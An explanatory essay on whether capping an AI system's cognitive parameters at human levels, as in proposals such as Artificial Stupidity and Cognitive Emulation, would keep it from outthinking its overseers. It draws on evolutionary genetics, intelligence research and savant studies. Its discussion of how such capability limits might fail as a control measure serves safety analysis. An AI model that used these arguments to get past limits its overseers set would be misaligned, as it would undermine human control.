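# Can staying within the human range of cognitive variation bound an AI system's capabilities?

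## What does the claim say, and what would follow from it?

Some AI safety plans to keep a system within human bounds rest on the claim that modest changes to the parameters of a humanlike mind cannot give it qualitatively new abilities. A mind is humanlike if it follows the general plan of the human mind, whether its builders copy a brain cell by cell or imitate human ways of thinking in software. A parameter is any adjustable quantity in a mind's make-up, such as the number of neurons, the learning rate, the level of random noise in the brain's signals, or working-memory span. Most people's working memory can hold a seven-digit phone number long enough to dial it, but not a twenty-digit one. "Parameter" here does not refer to weights, the numbers that an artificial neural network learns in training.

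An adjustment to a mind produces a qualitatively new ability if the mind can then succeed at a kind of task that minds without the adjustment almost always fail, however much time or practice they have. A slow reader and a fast reader differ only in degree, since both can finish a newspaper, but a dog can't read one however much it is trained. According to the claim, no modest adjustment would create a gap between the adjusted mind and ordinary people like the one between readers and dogs.

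Some design proposals depend on this claim. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests limiting a general AI's computing power and memory to make it safer. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a plan from the AI company Conjecture, would keep a system's capabilities within a human-like range. If the claim is true, builders could know in advance that a system will not outthink the people in charge of it, which would rule out one well-known way that humanity could catastrophically lose control of its machines. If it is false, a system could outthink those people even with every one of its settings in the human range.

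### The three steps of the safety argument

The argument from the claim to safety runs as follows:

1. A mind whose parameters lie within the human range has abilities within the human range.
2. A system made of such minds has power within the human range.
3. Societies can handle power within the human range.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold, and a defence of one is no defence of the rest.

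The claim that no new kinds of ability appear supports the inference from parameters to abilities but doesn't prove it. A mind with no new kind of ability could still fall outside the human range by calculating, remembering and planning rather better than the best human at each. So anyone who relies on the inference has to show both that no new kinds of ability appear and that the familiar kinds don't grow far past the human record. The usual argument against new kinds is the evolutionary one that chance mutation cannot produce people with new mental machinery, and it doesn't establish how far existing abilities could grow.

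A system of many minds raises a separate problem. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a future economy run by brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Hanson accepts something close to the claim. He says that brains are so complex, and scientists understand them so poorly, that nobody can usefully reorganize an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks". But in his scenario owners can copy an emulation a million times and run it at a thousand times human speed, and he thinks the economy may double every few weeks, even if no emulation is cleverer than the person it came from.

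Conjecture argues that existing laws and institutions already assume human limits on capability, so a system within those limits would fit the rules societies have. This is plausible up to a point, but every tyrant in history had abilities within the human range, and much of what restrains people has little to do with limited ability. People age, need sleep, fear prison, and can do very little without other people's help, while a machine with strictly human abilities might not be restrained in any of these ways.

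When a step fails, the builders lose an assurance, but the failure doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. A pocket calculator is better at long division than anyone alive, and it poses no threat. How much the lost assurance matters depends on which ability is outside the human range and by how much.

### Measuring the human range

The human range is the span of values observed among people. The phrase can refer to a parameter or to an ability, and the two spans can differ a lot in width. For example, height, a parameter of the body, commonly varies by a factor of about 1.5, while in speed over a mile, an ability, the fastest runners are about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Both estimates come from *The range of human intelligence* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. Training accounts for some of the gap in speed, which shows that a body's measurements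 alone do not determine what it can do.

The usual measure of mental ability is the general intelligence factor, or g. Pupils who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at copying a pattern with blocks, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. Scores on all mental tests correlate positively in this way, and g is the common factor that researchers extract statistically from the correlations. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the field, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report that g accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores when a varied group takes a varied set of tests. The evidence that a general factor exists is very strong. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies and found one in each, including studies by researchers who had denied that it existed. Researchers still don't know what causes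 it.

The other 60% or so reflects narrower skills, such as memory or speed, along with measurement error. A person therefore has no single position in the human range, and someone with an average g may have an outstanding memory. The problem is worse for machines, because g describes how people differ from one another and exists only because their skills tend to rise and fall together. If a machine's skills were not related in that way, an IQ score would be a poor guide to them, and designers who wanted to keep the machine within the human range would have to check each skill separately.

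Researchers express distance from the average in standard deviations (SD). Adult men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a man 14 centimetres taller than average stands at +2 SD. On IQ scales one SD is 15 points. If scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, high values thin out faster and faster:

| Distance above average | IQ score | Share of people at or above it | Number among 8 billion people |
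|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | about 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | about 250,000 |

On the same curve, only one person in a billion reaches +6 SD, which is about eight people alive today. These figures are less certain at the far end. Many real distributions look like a bell curve in the middle but have fatter tails, which makes extreme values more common than the table implies. Samples are also small. A publisher trying a new test on 2,000 people should expect two or three of them above +3 SD and most likely nobody above +4 SD, so the top of the scale is partly extrapolated. The upper edge of the human range in general also depends on how many people have lived and how many of them have been measured.

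Arguments about where the human range comes from use the term heritability, which is the share of the differences in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. High heritability does not limit how much a trait can change. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%. Yet *Fifty years of child height and weight in Japan and South Korea* notes that South Korean women are 20 centimetres taller than they were a century ago, and a population's genes do not change that much in four or five generations. Heritability does not imply a ceiling on intelligence either. Deary and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about 50% across all ages, with estimates as low as 20–30% in children and around 70% in adults, and they stress that each figure applies only to one sample at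 one time.

Heritability also doesn't measure what all people share. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* notes that genes direct the growth of five fingers on each hand, but much of the variation in the number comes from accidents with machinery. Genes also play a large part in building the common plan of the human mind, which hardly shows up in studies of differences because nearly everyone has it. A designer can learn something from those studies about variations on the plan, but much less about what it would take to change the plan itself.

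A trait is polygenic if very many genetic variants influence it, each with a small effect. Height is again an example. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* cites a study of 5.4 million people that linked 12,111 variants to it. Intelligence is polygenic too, and no one has found a single variant that accounts for high intelligence. Deary and colleagues report that three large studies in 2018 each linked between 148 and 205 regions of the genome to test scores, but that genetic scores built from the results predicted only 4–7% of the differences between people in new samples.

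### A limit on each parameter or on the combination

A designer could impose the human range on a mind's parameters in two ways. A per-parameter limit requires each parameter to lie within its own human range. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) proposed something like this, with separate restrictions on storage, working memory and processing. A joint limit requires the whole combination of parameters to be one that could plausibly occur in a person.

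Some adults are 2.1 metres tall, and some weigh 40 kilograms. A per-parameter limit would allow an adult who was both, because some adult has each value, but a joint limit would not, because a person that tall could hardly survive at that weight. Similarly, a mind with the widest memory span on record, the fastest learning and the least noise would pass every per-parameter check, even if nobody had ever had all three together.

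The choice may not matter much in practice, because single parameters seem to have a fairly weak link to ability. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.28 between total brain volume and intelligence in a sample of 18,426 middle-aged and older people in Britain. At that correlation, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 4 IQ points higher, on average. If this carried over to engineered minds, changing one setting by an ordinary amount would have little effect on ability.

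But the correlation may not carry over to an AI system, because it comes from people, in whom everything else about the brain varies as well. Men and women differ substantially in brain size and very little, if at all, in average intelligence, and Deary and colleagues think it likely that other features of the brain compensate for the difference in size. A designer could raise several helpful parameters together without any offsetting changes, and studies of single parameters would then poorly predict the result. Limiting each parameter separately would still allow this. A joint limit would rule it out, but to enforce one, the designer would have to know which combinations occur in people. Data are scarce even for single quantities, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy complain that standardized figures on human limits do not exist for many tasks.

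### The opposite inference

Much of the claim's appeal comes from how similar human brains are. Billions of slight variations on one plan have produced cleverer and less clever people but, it seems, no new kind of mind.

Some people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous start from the same fact and reach the opposite conclusion. In a 2023 version of this argument, all modern humans run on nearly the same hardware and have nearly the same "training data", from both the species' evolutionary past and the experience of a single life, yet they differ greatly in what they can do. Small differences in the brain's structure or way of learning must therefore have large effects, and engineers who make small tweaks to an AI system may produce large gains before adding any computing power.

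AI Impacts cites a 1957 study of scientific laboratories in which the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, but warns that it is unclear how much of such gaps comes from general mental ability and how much from learning or non-cognitive skills. Even taken at face value, a tenfold difference in output is a difference of degree, so the small-tweaks inference and the claim about new abilities could both be true if small changes greatly increased existing abilities. The inference is a stronger objection to the first step of the safety argument, which requires limits on levels of ability as well as kinds.

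Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects to inferring so much from human differences. Grace is responding to a related argument, that AI will pass quickly through the human range because the least and most intelligent people have almost identical brains. Grace replies that the smartest people may have better instances of the same brain design, rather than a better design. By analogy, a rocket car that barely crawls because of a broken fuel tank looks much like one that goes several hundred miles an hour, and can be fixed in an afternoon. Someone whose home-made car crawls at the same speed may need two centuries of engineering to match the fast one. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to improve the design.

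This reply gives good reason to doubt that AI built from scratch will improve quickly. It is much less reassuring for someone designing a humanlike mind, who starts with a design that already works and might find it comparatively easy to repair. A reader of Grace's article suggested that a single design may allow a wider range of intelligence than the one found in people. If harmful mutations account for much of the human variation, even the most able people probably carry some, and a mind with the same design but none of those mutations could exceed every human without any new machinery.

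## Does evolution show that small changes cannot build new abilities?

The best-known support for the claim comes from genetics. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, tried to explain how people can share one human nature when almost everyone has a unique set of genes. They argued that people hardly differ in the genes that build complicated mental machinery, and that the genes in which they do differ mostly make small adjustments to it. If they are right, nobody is born with a mental organ that other people lack, and human brains differ only in how the same machinery is tuned.

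### Why complex machinery has to be universal

A complex adaptation, such as the eye, is an evolved mechanism that works only when many genes act together. Tooby and Cosmides compare such mechanisms to a car engine. A slightly better or worse part changes how well the engine runs, but a radically different part stops it unless somebody changes the other parts to match. Engineers can make all those changes together, but mutations are random, so the right set almost never turns up at once. Natural selection therefore has to build complex machinery in small steps, each of which works with what is already there.

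One gene is far too few to specify an organ. Even bacteria depend on sets of more than 50 genes working together, and Tooby and Cosmides say that the human female reproductive system needs thousands.

Sexual reproduction breaks up any set of genes that only some people have, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose a woman had a new mental organ that depended on 20 genes, each on a different chromosome. If she had one copy of each and her partner had none, the chance of a child inheriting all 20 would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An ability that depends on many genes can therefore be inherited reliably only if practically everyone has all of them.

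A species can still contain more than one design. Men carry the genes for building a uterus, and women carry nearly all the genes for building a male body. A single gene on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active. Tooby and Cosmides call this a genetic switch. A cue from the environment can also act as the switch. In alligators, egg temperature determines the sex of the young. Either way, every member of the species has the instructions for both designs.

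Most inherited psychological differences are therefore quantitative, such as how easily a person loses their temper. Tooby and Cosmides suggest picturing these differences by imagining identical brains, each with 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places and a few larger ones. They think parasites are the main reason for so much variety. Parasites that have adapted to one person's proteins do less well in someone whose proteins differ, so selection favours chemical diversity, which incidentally makes brains work slightly differently.

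### One in a million

Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, gives a popular version of the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes and one person in ten has each of them, independently of the others. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Yudkowsky concludes that there can be no "X-Men", the comic-book mutants with powers that ordinary people lack. He argues that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as anyone else, perhaps with a dozen fairly common small improvements that happened to work well together. Each of Einstein's children would have inherited about half of them.

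At odds of one in a million, about 8,000 people alive today would have the complete mechanism, so the odds alone do not rule out mutants. X-Men are impossible because no natural process could have designed the mechanism. Each gene helps only those carriers who also have the other five, which is one carrier in 100,000. If the whole mechanism gave its owner 10% more surviving children, the average carrier of one of the genes would have only 0.0001% more. Geneticists commonly estimate that our ancestors' breeding population was around 10,000 for long periods, and in a population of that size, chance outweighs any advantage below about 0.005%. Selection therefore could not have made the six genes more common or fitted their effects to one another.

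A reader of the essay objected to its premise that gene A must be nearly universal before selection can do much for a gene B that depends on it. If 20% of people have A, B helps a fifth of its carriers and can still spread as long as it doesn't harm the others. The reader is right, but the objection quickly becomes weaker the more genes B depends on. If B needed five other genes, each found in 20% of people, it would help only about one carrier in 3,000.

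Even so, some people can have a simple improvement that others lack for a long time. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it. The argument for universality is therefore strong for machinery with dozens of parts and weak for changes that involve one, two or three genes.

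### Switches and supergenes

Selection can also maintain several variants indefinitely if each does better when it is rare. Birds that have learned to look for brown moths overlook green ones until green moths become common, so both colours persist. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that different kinds of human personality might persist in the same way. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a proposal that sociopathy does, because cheats prosper only while most people are honest. This kind of selection explains why variant genes survive, but not how dozens of them would stay together through sexual reproduction, so a complicated alternative design would still need a switch.

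In *Evolutionary Psychology*, a critique of Tooby and Cosmides's school, Buller argues that their reasoning would rule out inherited types in every sexual species, yet such types exist. Males of one small marine crustacean come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small ones sneak past the guards, and medium ones get in by imitating the females' courtship display. The differences are genetic, and the three types reproduce equally successfully. But Tooby and Cosmides had allowed for genetic switches, and Buller's example requires nothing more. Buller adds that humans may have many other differences that depend on a single gene, as sex does. That may be true, but a gene that only selects or adjusts machinery whose plans everyone carries gives its owner no new machinery.

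Supergenes are a more serious difficulty. A supergene is a block of neighbouring genes that parents pass on as a unit. It usually forms when a stretch of chromosome breaks off and reattaches in reverse. The reversed and unreversed versions can't exchange pieces normally, so the genes inside each version stay together.

The ruff, a wading bird, has three types of male, determined by a supergene of about 125 genes. Most males have dark plumes and defend small display territories, some have pale plumes and share other males' territories, and a few look like females and steal matings. In the white-throated sparrow, a reversed section of a chromosome contains roughly a thousand genes. Birds that have it grow white head stripes and sing and fight more, while those without it have tan stripes and put more effort into feeding their young. Both species inherit whole packages of appearance and behaviour,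 contrary to the argument that recombination makes this impossible.

Tooby and Cosmides knew that genes could be linked, but wrote that there was no evidence of 100 functional genes ever having joined into one supergene in humans. This still seems to be true for cognition. Humans do have reversed sections of chromosome, and the best-studied one, on chromosome 17, is about 900,000 DNA letters long and includes several genes active in the brain. Researchers have linked its two versions to different risks of certain brain diseases and to small average differences in personality scores, but nobody has found that either version gives people a separate kind of mind. A common supergene with a large effect on intelligence should have stood out in the genetic studies that Deary and colleagues reviewed, which found hundreds of regions with tiny effects. A very rare one could have escaped notice.

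Even the birds' supergenes may not build new mental mechanisms. The sparrow's supergene includes a gene for an oestrogen receptor. When researchers reduced the activity of that one gene in the brains of white-striped birds, the birds became about as peaceable as tan-striped ones. At least for aggression, much of the supergene's effect seems to come from changing how strongly an existing circuit responds to a hormone.

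### Old machinery, new abilities

So there is good evidence that no one is born with new mental machinery made of many parts. But the claim about AI concerns abilities, and it would be false if ordinary machinery, tuned differently, could let someone succeed at something everyone else fails at.

Tooby and Cosmides themselves explain how a difference in tuning can look like a difference in machinery. They suppose that everyone has the same mechanism for learning to fear snakes, but its threshold varies from person to person. After the same experience, one person could develop a phobia while another doesn't, as if the second lacked the mechanism.

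The ability to digest milk as an adult has a similar explanation. Nearly all babies produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, but most people produce much less of it after infancy. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, put the worldwide share of adults who keep producing it at 35%. These adults have the same parts as other adults, but one gene stays active for longer, so they can live on a food that makes many others ill. Whether anything comparable happens in minds is an empirical question, and savants, whose skill in one field far exceeds their general level, are the obvious people to study.

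Animal breeding shows how far retuning can go in a short time. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarises a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, whose claims about differences between human populations are heavily disputed. They accept that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but argue that minor changes can have powerful effects, and dogs are one of their examples. A border collie reportedly learns a new command after 5 repetitions and then obeys it 95% of the time, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 repetitions and obeys 25% of the time. This is a difference of degree, and some of it may reflect willingness rather than ability. But most modern dog breeds are at most a couple of centuries old, so the gap did not require a new complex adaptation.

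People also acquire abilities that no gene was selected to provide. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so a reading organ has had no chance to evolve. Children learn to read with parts of the brain that evolved for vision and speech. Buller describes a process that would make this possible, in which genes direct the growth of surplus brain cells and connections, and experience then prunes them into specialised circuits. Newborns, for example, seem to prefer looking at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they gradually develop full face recognition from that simple bias. Researchers disagree about how much of the mind develops this way, but reading at least shows that a brain can form specialised circuits for a task that played no part in its evolution.

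Reading does not count as a qualitatively new ability here, because most illiterate adults could learn it. But it shows that nobody can list everything the shared machinery can do by asking what it evolved for. Small inherited differences can also affect reading. Tooby and Cosmides count dyslexia among the minor modifications that make a good design work less well. If a minor difference can make one learned skill very hard, a different one might make some other skill easy, including one that nobody has yet managed to learn.

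Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that relatively minor neurological changes might greatly improve people's capacity for formal mathematics and literacy, since there has been little specific selection for either. This is a conjecture, since they don't identify any such change, but the argument from recombination doesn't count against it.

### Algernon's law

That argument hardly applies to simple changes, which may need only one gene, but a separate principle called Algernon's law does. Yudkowsky (1996) states it in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which surgery temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant. The reasoning is that if one mutation could make people much cleverer without any disadvantage, it would have occurred many times among our ancestors.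 Its carriers would have had more children, and by now everyone would have it. In *The Algernon Argument* (2010), Gwern applies the idea to drugs that are supposed to raise intelligence and is sceptical of most of them, with stimulants among the exceptions.

Even together with the argument from recombination, the law does not rule out large improvements in intelligence. Complicated improvements cannot arise in one person, and simple ones are either universal already or have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits for reproduction. A simple change could therefore still make people much more intelligent, but under the law they would have left fewer descendants in the conditions in which humans evolved. The builder of a machine has no reason to care about that, so the law sets no ceiling on a machine's intelligence unless the machine would have the same drawbacks.

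Bostrom and Sandberg offer a way to find out, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an improvement to the human body or mind should ask why people have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer: changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

A trade-off has changed if something that was a heavy burden for our ancestors is now a light one. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60% of metabolism. Our ancestors were often short of food, and a baby's head had to fit through a birth canal whose size was limited by upright walking. More growth after birth would have made birth easier but prolonged a dangerous stage of life. These pressures could have kept brains small even if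 larger ones would have thought better.

None of these constraints applies to a machine. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a single high-end AI chip can draw 700 watts or more, and childbirth doesn't limit the size of a data centre. If energy and head size limited human intelligence, a designer who copied the brain's plan could go well past that limit.

Other trade-offs arise within the mind itself, and a machine might not escape them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors had to keep watching for predators, which made it harder to concentrate on one thing for hours. A machine in a guarded building doesn't need to watch for predators, but it may still overlook other things if it concentrates harder on one. Similarly, artificial networks that learn quickly from new experience tend to overwrite what they learned before. If the human learning rate is a compromise between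 learning quickly and retaining old memories, raising it could damage an emulated brain's memory as much as a living one's.

Often nobody knows which kind of drawback a change would have. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are poorly understood. The designer of a humanlike mind would face the same uncertainty about many of its parameters.

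Value discordance means that people want something other than what selection favoured. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical talent, which might be worth having even if it reduced how many descendants a person had. The gap is wider for machines, because a machine doesn't need to attract a mate, bring up children or fight infections. Its designers would lose nothing from a change that improved its reasoning but made it worse at all three.

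Evolutionary restrictions are improvements that natural selection could not produce or has not had time to spread. For example, no living cell could make a high-performance silicon chip, even if one might be useful in the brain. *What is Algernon’s Law?*, a short critique of the principle, gives the example of iodised salt, a cheap addition to the diet that greatly improves public health and that no mutation could have supplied.

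Sometimes evolution cannot reach a better design because the designs in between are worse than the present one. Bostrom and Sandberg think our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous inflammation, so selection could not get rid of the organ by shrinking it gradually.

All three kinds of exception apply to machines, the first two more strongly than to people. None of them shows how large the possible improvements are. Algernon's law gives no reason to think that the human brain is close to the best a design of its kind can do, even with unlimited power and space, though it might be.

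### Changing many parts at once

A surgeon can remove an appendix in an hour, without it passing through the dangerous intermediate sizes. Bostrom and colleagues note more generally that engineers can start from a goal, work out which changes it requires, and make them all "in one go". Tooby and Cosmides made a similar point about cars and computers in 1990, contrasting engineers' coordinated changes with the random changes of mutation. A reply beneath *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* states that the essay's principle does not hold for human artefacts, because people can make many coordinated changes at once.

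Software also avoids the scattering of genes that the argument depends on. Tooby and Cosmides note that an organism that reproduced by cloning would pass on its design intact, and copying a program has the same effect. A person with 20 rare genes would pass the full set to about one child in a million, but a software mind with 20 unusual settings would pass them all to every copy.

Engineers would still have to find changes that fit together, but they could do this by trial and error even if Hanson is right that brains are too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an emulation deliberately. They could alter a dozen parameters at once, test the result and try another combination if it failed. In human evolution, every intermediate design had to survive and have children, whereas a failed version of a software mind need not work at all. So even if each alteration were modest, the search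 could reach designs that natural selection could not.

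## Do savants have abilities that other people cannot acquire?

Savants seem to have brains with ordinary parts but settings so unusual that they can do things nobody else can. After a 20-minute helicopter flight over New York, the British artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of the city, reportedly with the right number of windows and floors in every building. Other savants are said to see at a glance that there are 163 peas on a plate, or to remember every word they have ever heard. If such stories are true, and other people could never learn to do the same, then genetic quirks or brain injuries sometimes produce qualitatively new abilities, and the claim is false.

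Participants in an online discussion in June 2025 raised this objection to Yudkowsky's argument against X-Men and offered two explanations for savants' abilities. One participant, who had looked into savants as a graduate student in cognitive psychology, had found that each of them practised their skill an enormous amount and was bad at other things because they had spent no time on them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the brain's algorithms, called this the "motivation theory". He also described a second theory, that savants' brains learn with unusual settings, such as a different learning rate or density of nerve fibres. He thinks that practice explains most or all of what savants do with dates and large numbers, but that no amount of it would let an ordinary person memorise a whole book in one sitting.

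Both theories could be true of the same person, since unusual settings may make someone want to study calendars all day. If a savant's skill comes from practice, anyone with enough time could acquire it, so it isn't a qualitatively new ability. But if it comes from unusual settings, a designer who can adjust those settings might be able to produce it on purpose.

### Who counts as a savant

A savant's skill must be far above the person's general level of ability, but it need not be remarkable compared with other people's skills. Treffert (2009), in *The savant syndrome*, describes a spectrum. People with "splinter skills" memorise things like sports results, licence plates or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors. "Talented" savants have a musical, artistic or other skill that is conspicuous beside their disability, and "prodigious" savants have one that would be spectacular in anybody. Only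 prodigious savants could be evidence of abilities that other people cannot acquire. Treffert, a psychiatrist who studied savants for decades, thought that fewer than 100 were alive. He based that figure on personal experience, not a count, and Warne (2026), in *What Is Savant Syndrome?*, still relies on it.

Treffert estimates that about half of savants are autistic and that the rest have some other developmental disability, brain injury or disease. Estimates of how many autistic people have savant skills range from under 1% to over 60%, largely because researchers define the skills differently. Beate Hermelin, who spent 20 years testing savants, put the share at one or two in 200. The psychologist Bernard Rimland relied on parents' reports of special abilities. In 2009, Patricia Howlin and colleagues required a skill above both the person's own general level and the population norm, or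 a similar peak on an intelligence test. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* also required a skill to exceed both levels, but included skills that people had since lost.

| Source | People studied | What counted | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 5,400 autistic children | A special ability, according to parents | 10% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 autistic people, average age 24 | A skill above own level and population norm, or a peak on an intelligence test | 29% |
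| *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* | A large group of autistic people | A skill above own level and that of others the same age, now or in the past | 63% |

A child who draws better than most classmates could qualify under some of these definitions, so the high percentages are weak evidence of superhuman ability. Establishing whether an ability is superhuman requires looking at particular skills and checking whether ordinary people have matched them.

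### Naming the day of the week

Calendar calculators can name the weekday of a date in the distant past or future, often within seconds. It looks miraculous, but it takes only a little arithmetic. An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so a given date moves on by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between. Here is the calculation for 7 June 1967:

1. 1 January 1900 was a Monday. By 1 January 1967, 67 years had passed and 16 of them had been leap years, so the weekday had moved on by 67 + 16 = 83 days. That is 11 weeks and 6 days, and six days after Monday is Sunday, so 1967 began on a Sunday.
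2. 7 June comes 157 days after 1 January in an ordinary year. That is 22 weeks and 3 days, and three days after Sunday is Wednesday.

Someone who has memorised a number for each month can skip most of the second step. The calendar also repeats every 400 years, because 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks. So 7 June 2367 will be a Wednesday too, as will 7 June 40367.

This repetition explains how savants can cover very long spans of time. In *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants, Experts with the Calendar*, Horwitz, Deming and Winter (1969) studied George and Charlie, identical twins who could name the weekday for a date in any year. They concluded that the twins subtracted multiples of 400 to reach a year whose calendar they knew, so remote dates needed only one extra step.

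Most savants who can name the weekday of a date can't explain how they do it, and many are too poor at arithmetic to work through a formula. They seem to absorb the calendar's regularities from long exposure. In any ordinary year, 1 March and 1 November fall on the same weekday, and savants name the weekday of the second date more quickly just after being asked about the first, according to Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*. Some savants use private codes. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes an autistic savant, FC, who thinks of the week as seven musical notes, from C for Monday to B for Sunday. He named the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates. His parents knew that calendars had interested him since he was six, but not that he could name weekdays from dates.

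To test how easily other people can learn the skill, Hughes and colleagues gave 58 people only about 35 minutes of online training in the rules for one year, 2015. Thirteen were autistic savants with other skills, ten were autistic people without savant skills, and 35 were neither autistic nor savants. Guessing would have got one answer in seven right. The non-autistic group got 77% right, the savants 74% and the other autistic people 58%, though the differences could have been due to chance. The savants were also more than five seconds slower on the harder questions, which the researchers attribute to more careful checking. The results slightly overstate how well beginners do, because the researchers excluded six people who had scored below chance and the test covered only one year.

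With much more practice, people without autism can reach the savants' level at calendar calculation. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, studied YV, a gregarious man with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science who can correctly name the weekdays of up to 93 dates in a minute. He can explain his method, which takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date. The education magazine Tes reported that the psychologist Richard Cowan compared a Princeton mathematics professor with six savants on twentieth-century dates, and the professor beat all but one of them. By Rimland's account, a graduate student called Benj Langdon set out to match George and Charlie in the 1960s. He practised with a memorised table for a long time without reaching their speed, and then one day the answers came to him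 without the intermediate steps.

Most people can learn calendar calculation, but autistic calendar calculators may still have an edge. The watch magazine Europa Star reports that they are faster than other calculators and make fewer mistakes, but the samples are tiny. One comparison described in Jarrett (2009), *Calendar calculating savants with autism*, had three people in each group. Some autistic calculators also learn very early and with little help. Cowan tested two boys aged five and six who had already worked out regularities in the calendar and were exceptional at arithmetic for their age, and he doubts that practice alone explains their abilities. Pring and Hermelin gave a calendar savant, a secretary and a mathematics professor some unfamiliar puzzles that linked letters to numbers, and only the savant made no mistakes at the start. One man's results don't establish much, but being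 unusually quick to notice rules would explain why some children teach themselves a skill that others learn only from a tutorial.

### Memorising digits and books

In the late 1970s the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson paid a student to practise repeating strings of digits that they read out at one per second. At first he managed about seven, like most people. After about 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. His span dropped back to about six when the researchers switched to letters, which showed that he had learned a technique for digits without increasing his general working-memory span.

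Memory champions also rely on technique. In 2003 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues scanned the brains of ten exceptional memorisers, most of them leading competitors at the World Memory Championships. They found no structural differences from ordinary brains and no exceptional intelligence. Nine of the ten used the method of loci, which involves imagining items at points along a familiar route and then mentally walking the route again to recall them. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues taught the method to beginners for half an hour a day over six weeks. The beginners could recall between 26 and 30 words from a list of 72 before the training, and about 35 more afterwards. Untrained people who retook the test improved by seven words. The trained group's patterns of brain connectivity also came to resemble those of memory champions.

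In *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism*, Rieznik, Lebedev and Sigman (2017) take such results as evidence that extraordinary memory and calculation generally come from tricks that ordinary people can learn. The evidence supports them for digits and word lists, but it is less clear that they are right about Solomon Shereshevsky and Kim Peek, the two people Byrnes cites as examples of unusual settings.

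Shereshevsky was a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria tested over almost 30 years from the 1920s. He could repeat lists of 70 words or numbers, and sometimes recalled a list correctly when Luria asked about it without warning 15 years later. Words and numbers gave him vivid involuntary sensations of colour, taste and texture, a condition called synaesthesia. But he also pictured the items on a list along familiar Moscow streets, a technique that memory competitors use today. He once left out the word "egg" because he had pictured the egg against a white wall and didn't notice it as he mentally walked past. He took about three minutes to learn a table of 50 digits, whereas today's best competitors memorise more than 500 in five minutes. His synaesthesia probably made the technique easier to discover and the images harder to forget, but only his recall after 15 years looks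 unusual compared with what these competitors can do.

Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is much harder to explain by technique. Treffert reports that Peek memorised more than 6,000 books, along with area codes, postcodes and the maps at the front of telephone directories. He read very fast, scanning one page with his left eye and the other with his right. Nobody describes him placing images along a route. His brain also lacked the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves, and had other substantial damage.

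Many Muslims have memorised the whole Quran, which is about 77,000 words long, but this usually takes years of daily study. At three years per book, memorising 6,000 books would take 18,000 years. So if Peek remembered thousands of books almost word for word after one quick reading, no one else could have acquired the same memory through practice. But the totals seem to come from people who knew and admired him rather than from controlled tests. Many people saw him answer obscure questions about what he had read, so his memory was almost certainly extraordinary, but remembering most of the facts in a book is much easier than remembering its text.

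### Drawing a city

Treffert writes that Wiltshire flew over Rome for 45 minutes and then spent three days drawing the city on a canvas five and a half yards long. Treffert calls the drawing "impeccably accurate", but Rieznik and colleagues object that, as far as they know, no study has confirmed or measured its accuracy. Someone could do so without much difficulty by picking a few hundred buildings at random, photographing them from the flight path and counting how many windows, floors and positions Wiltshire got right.

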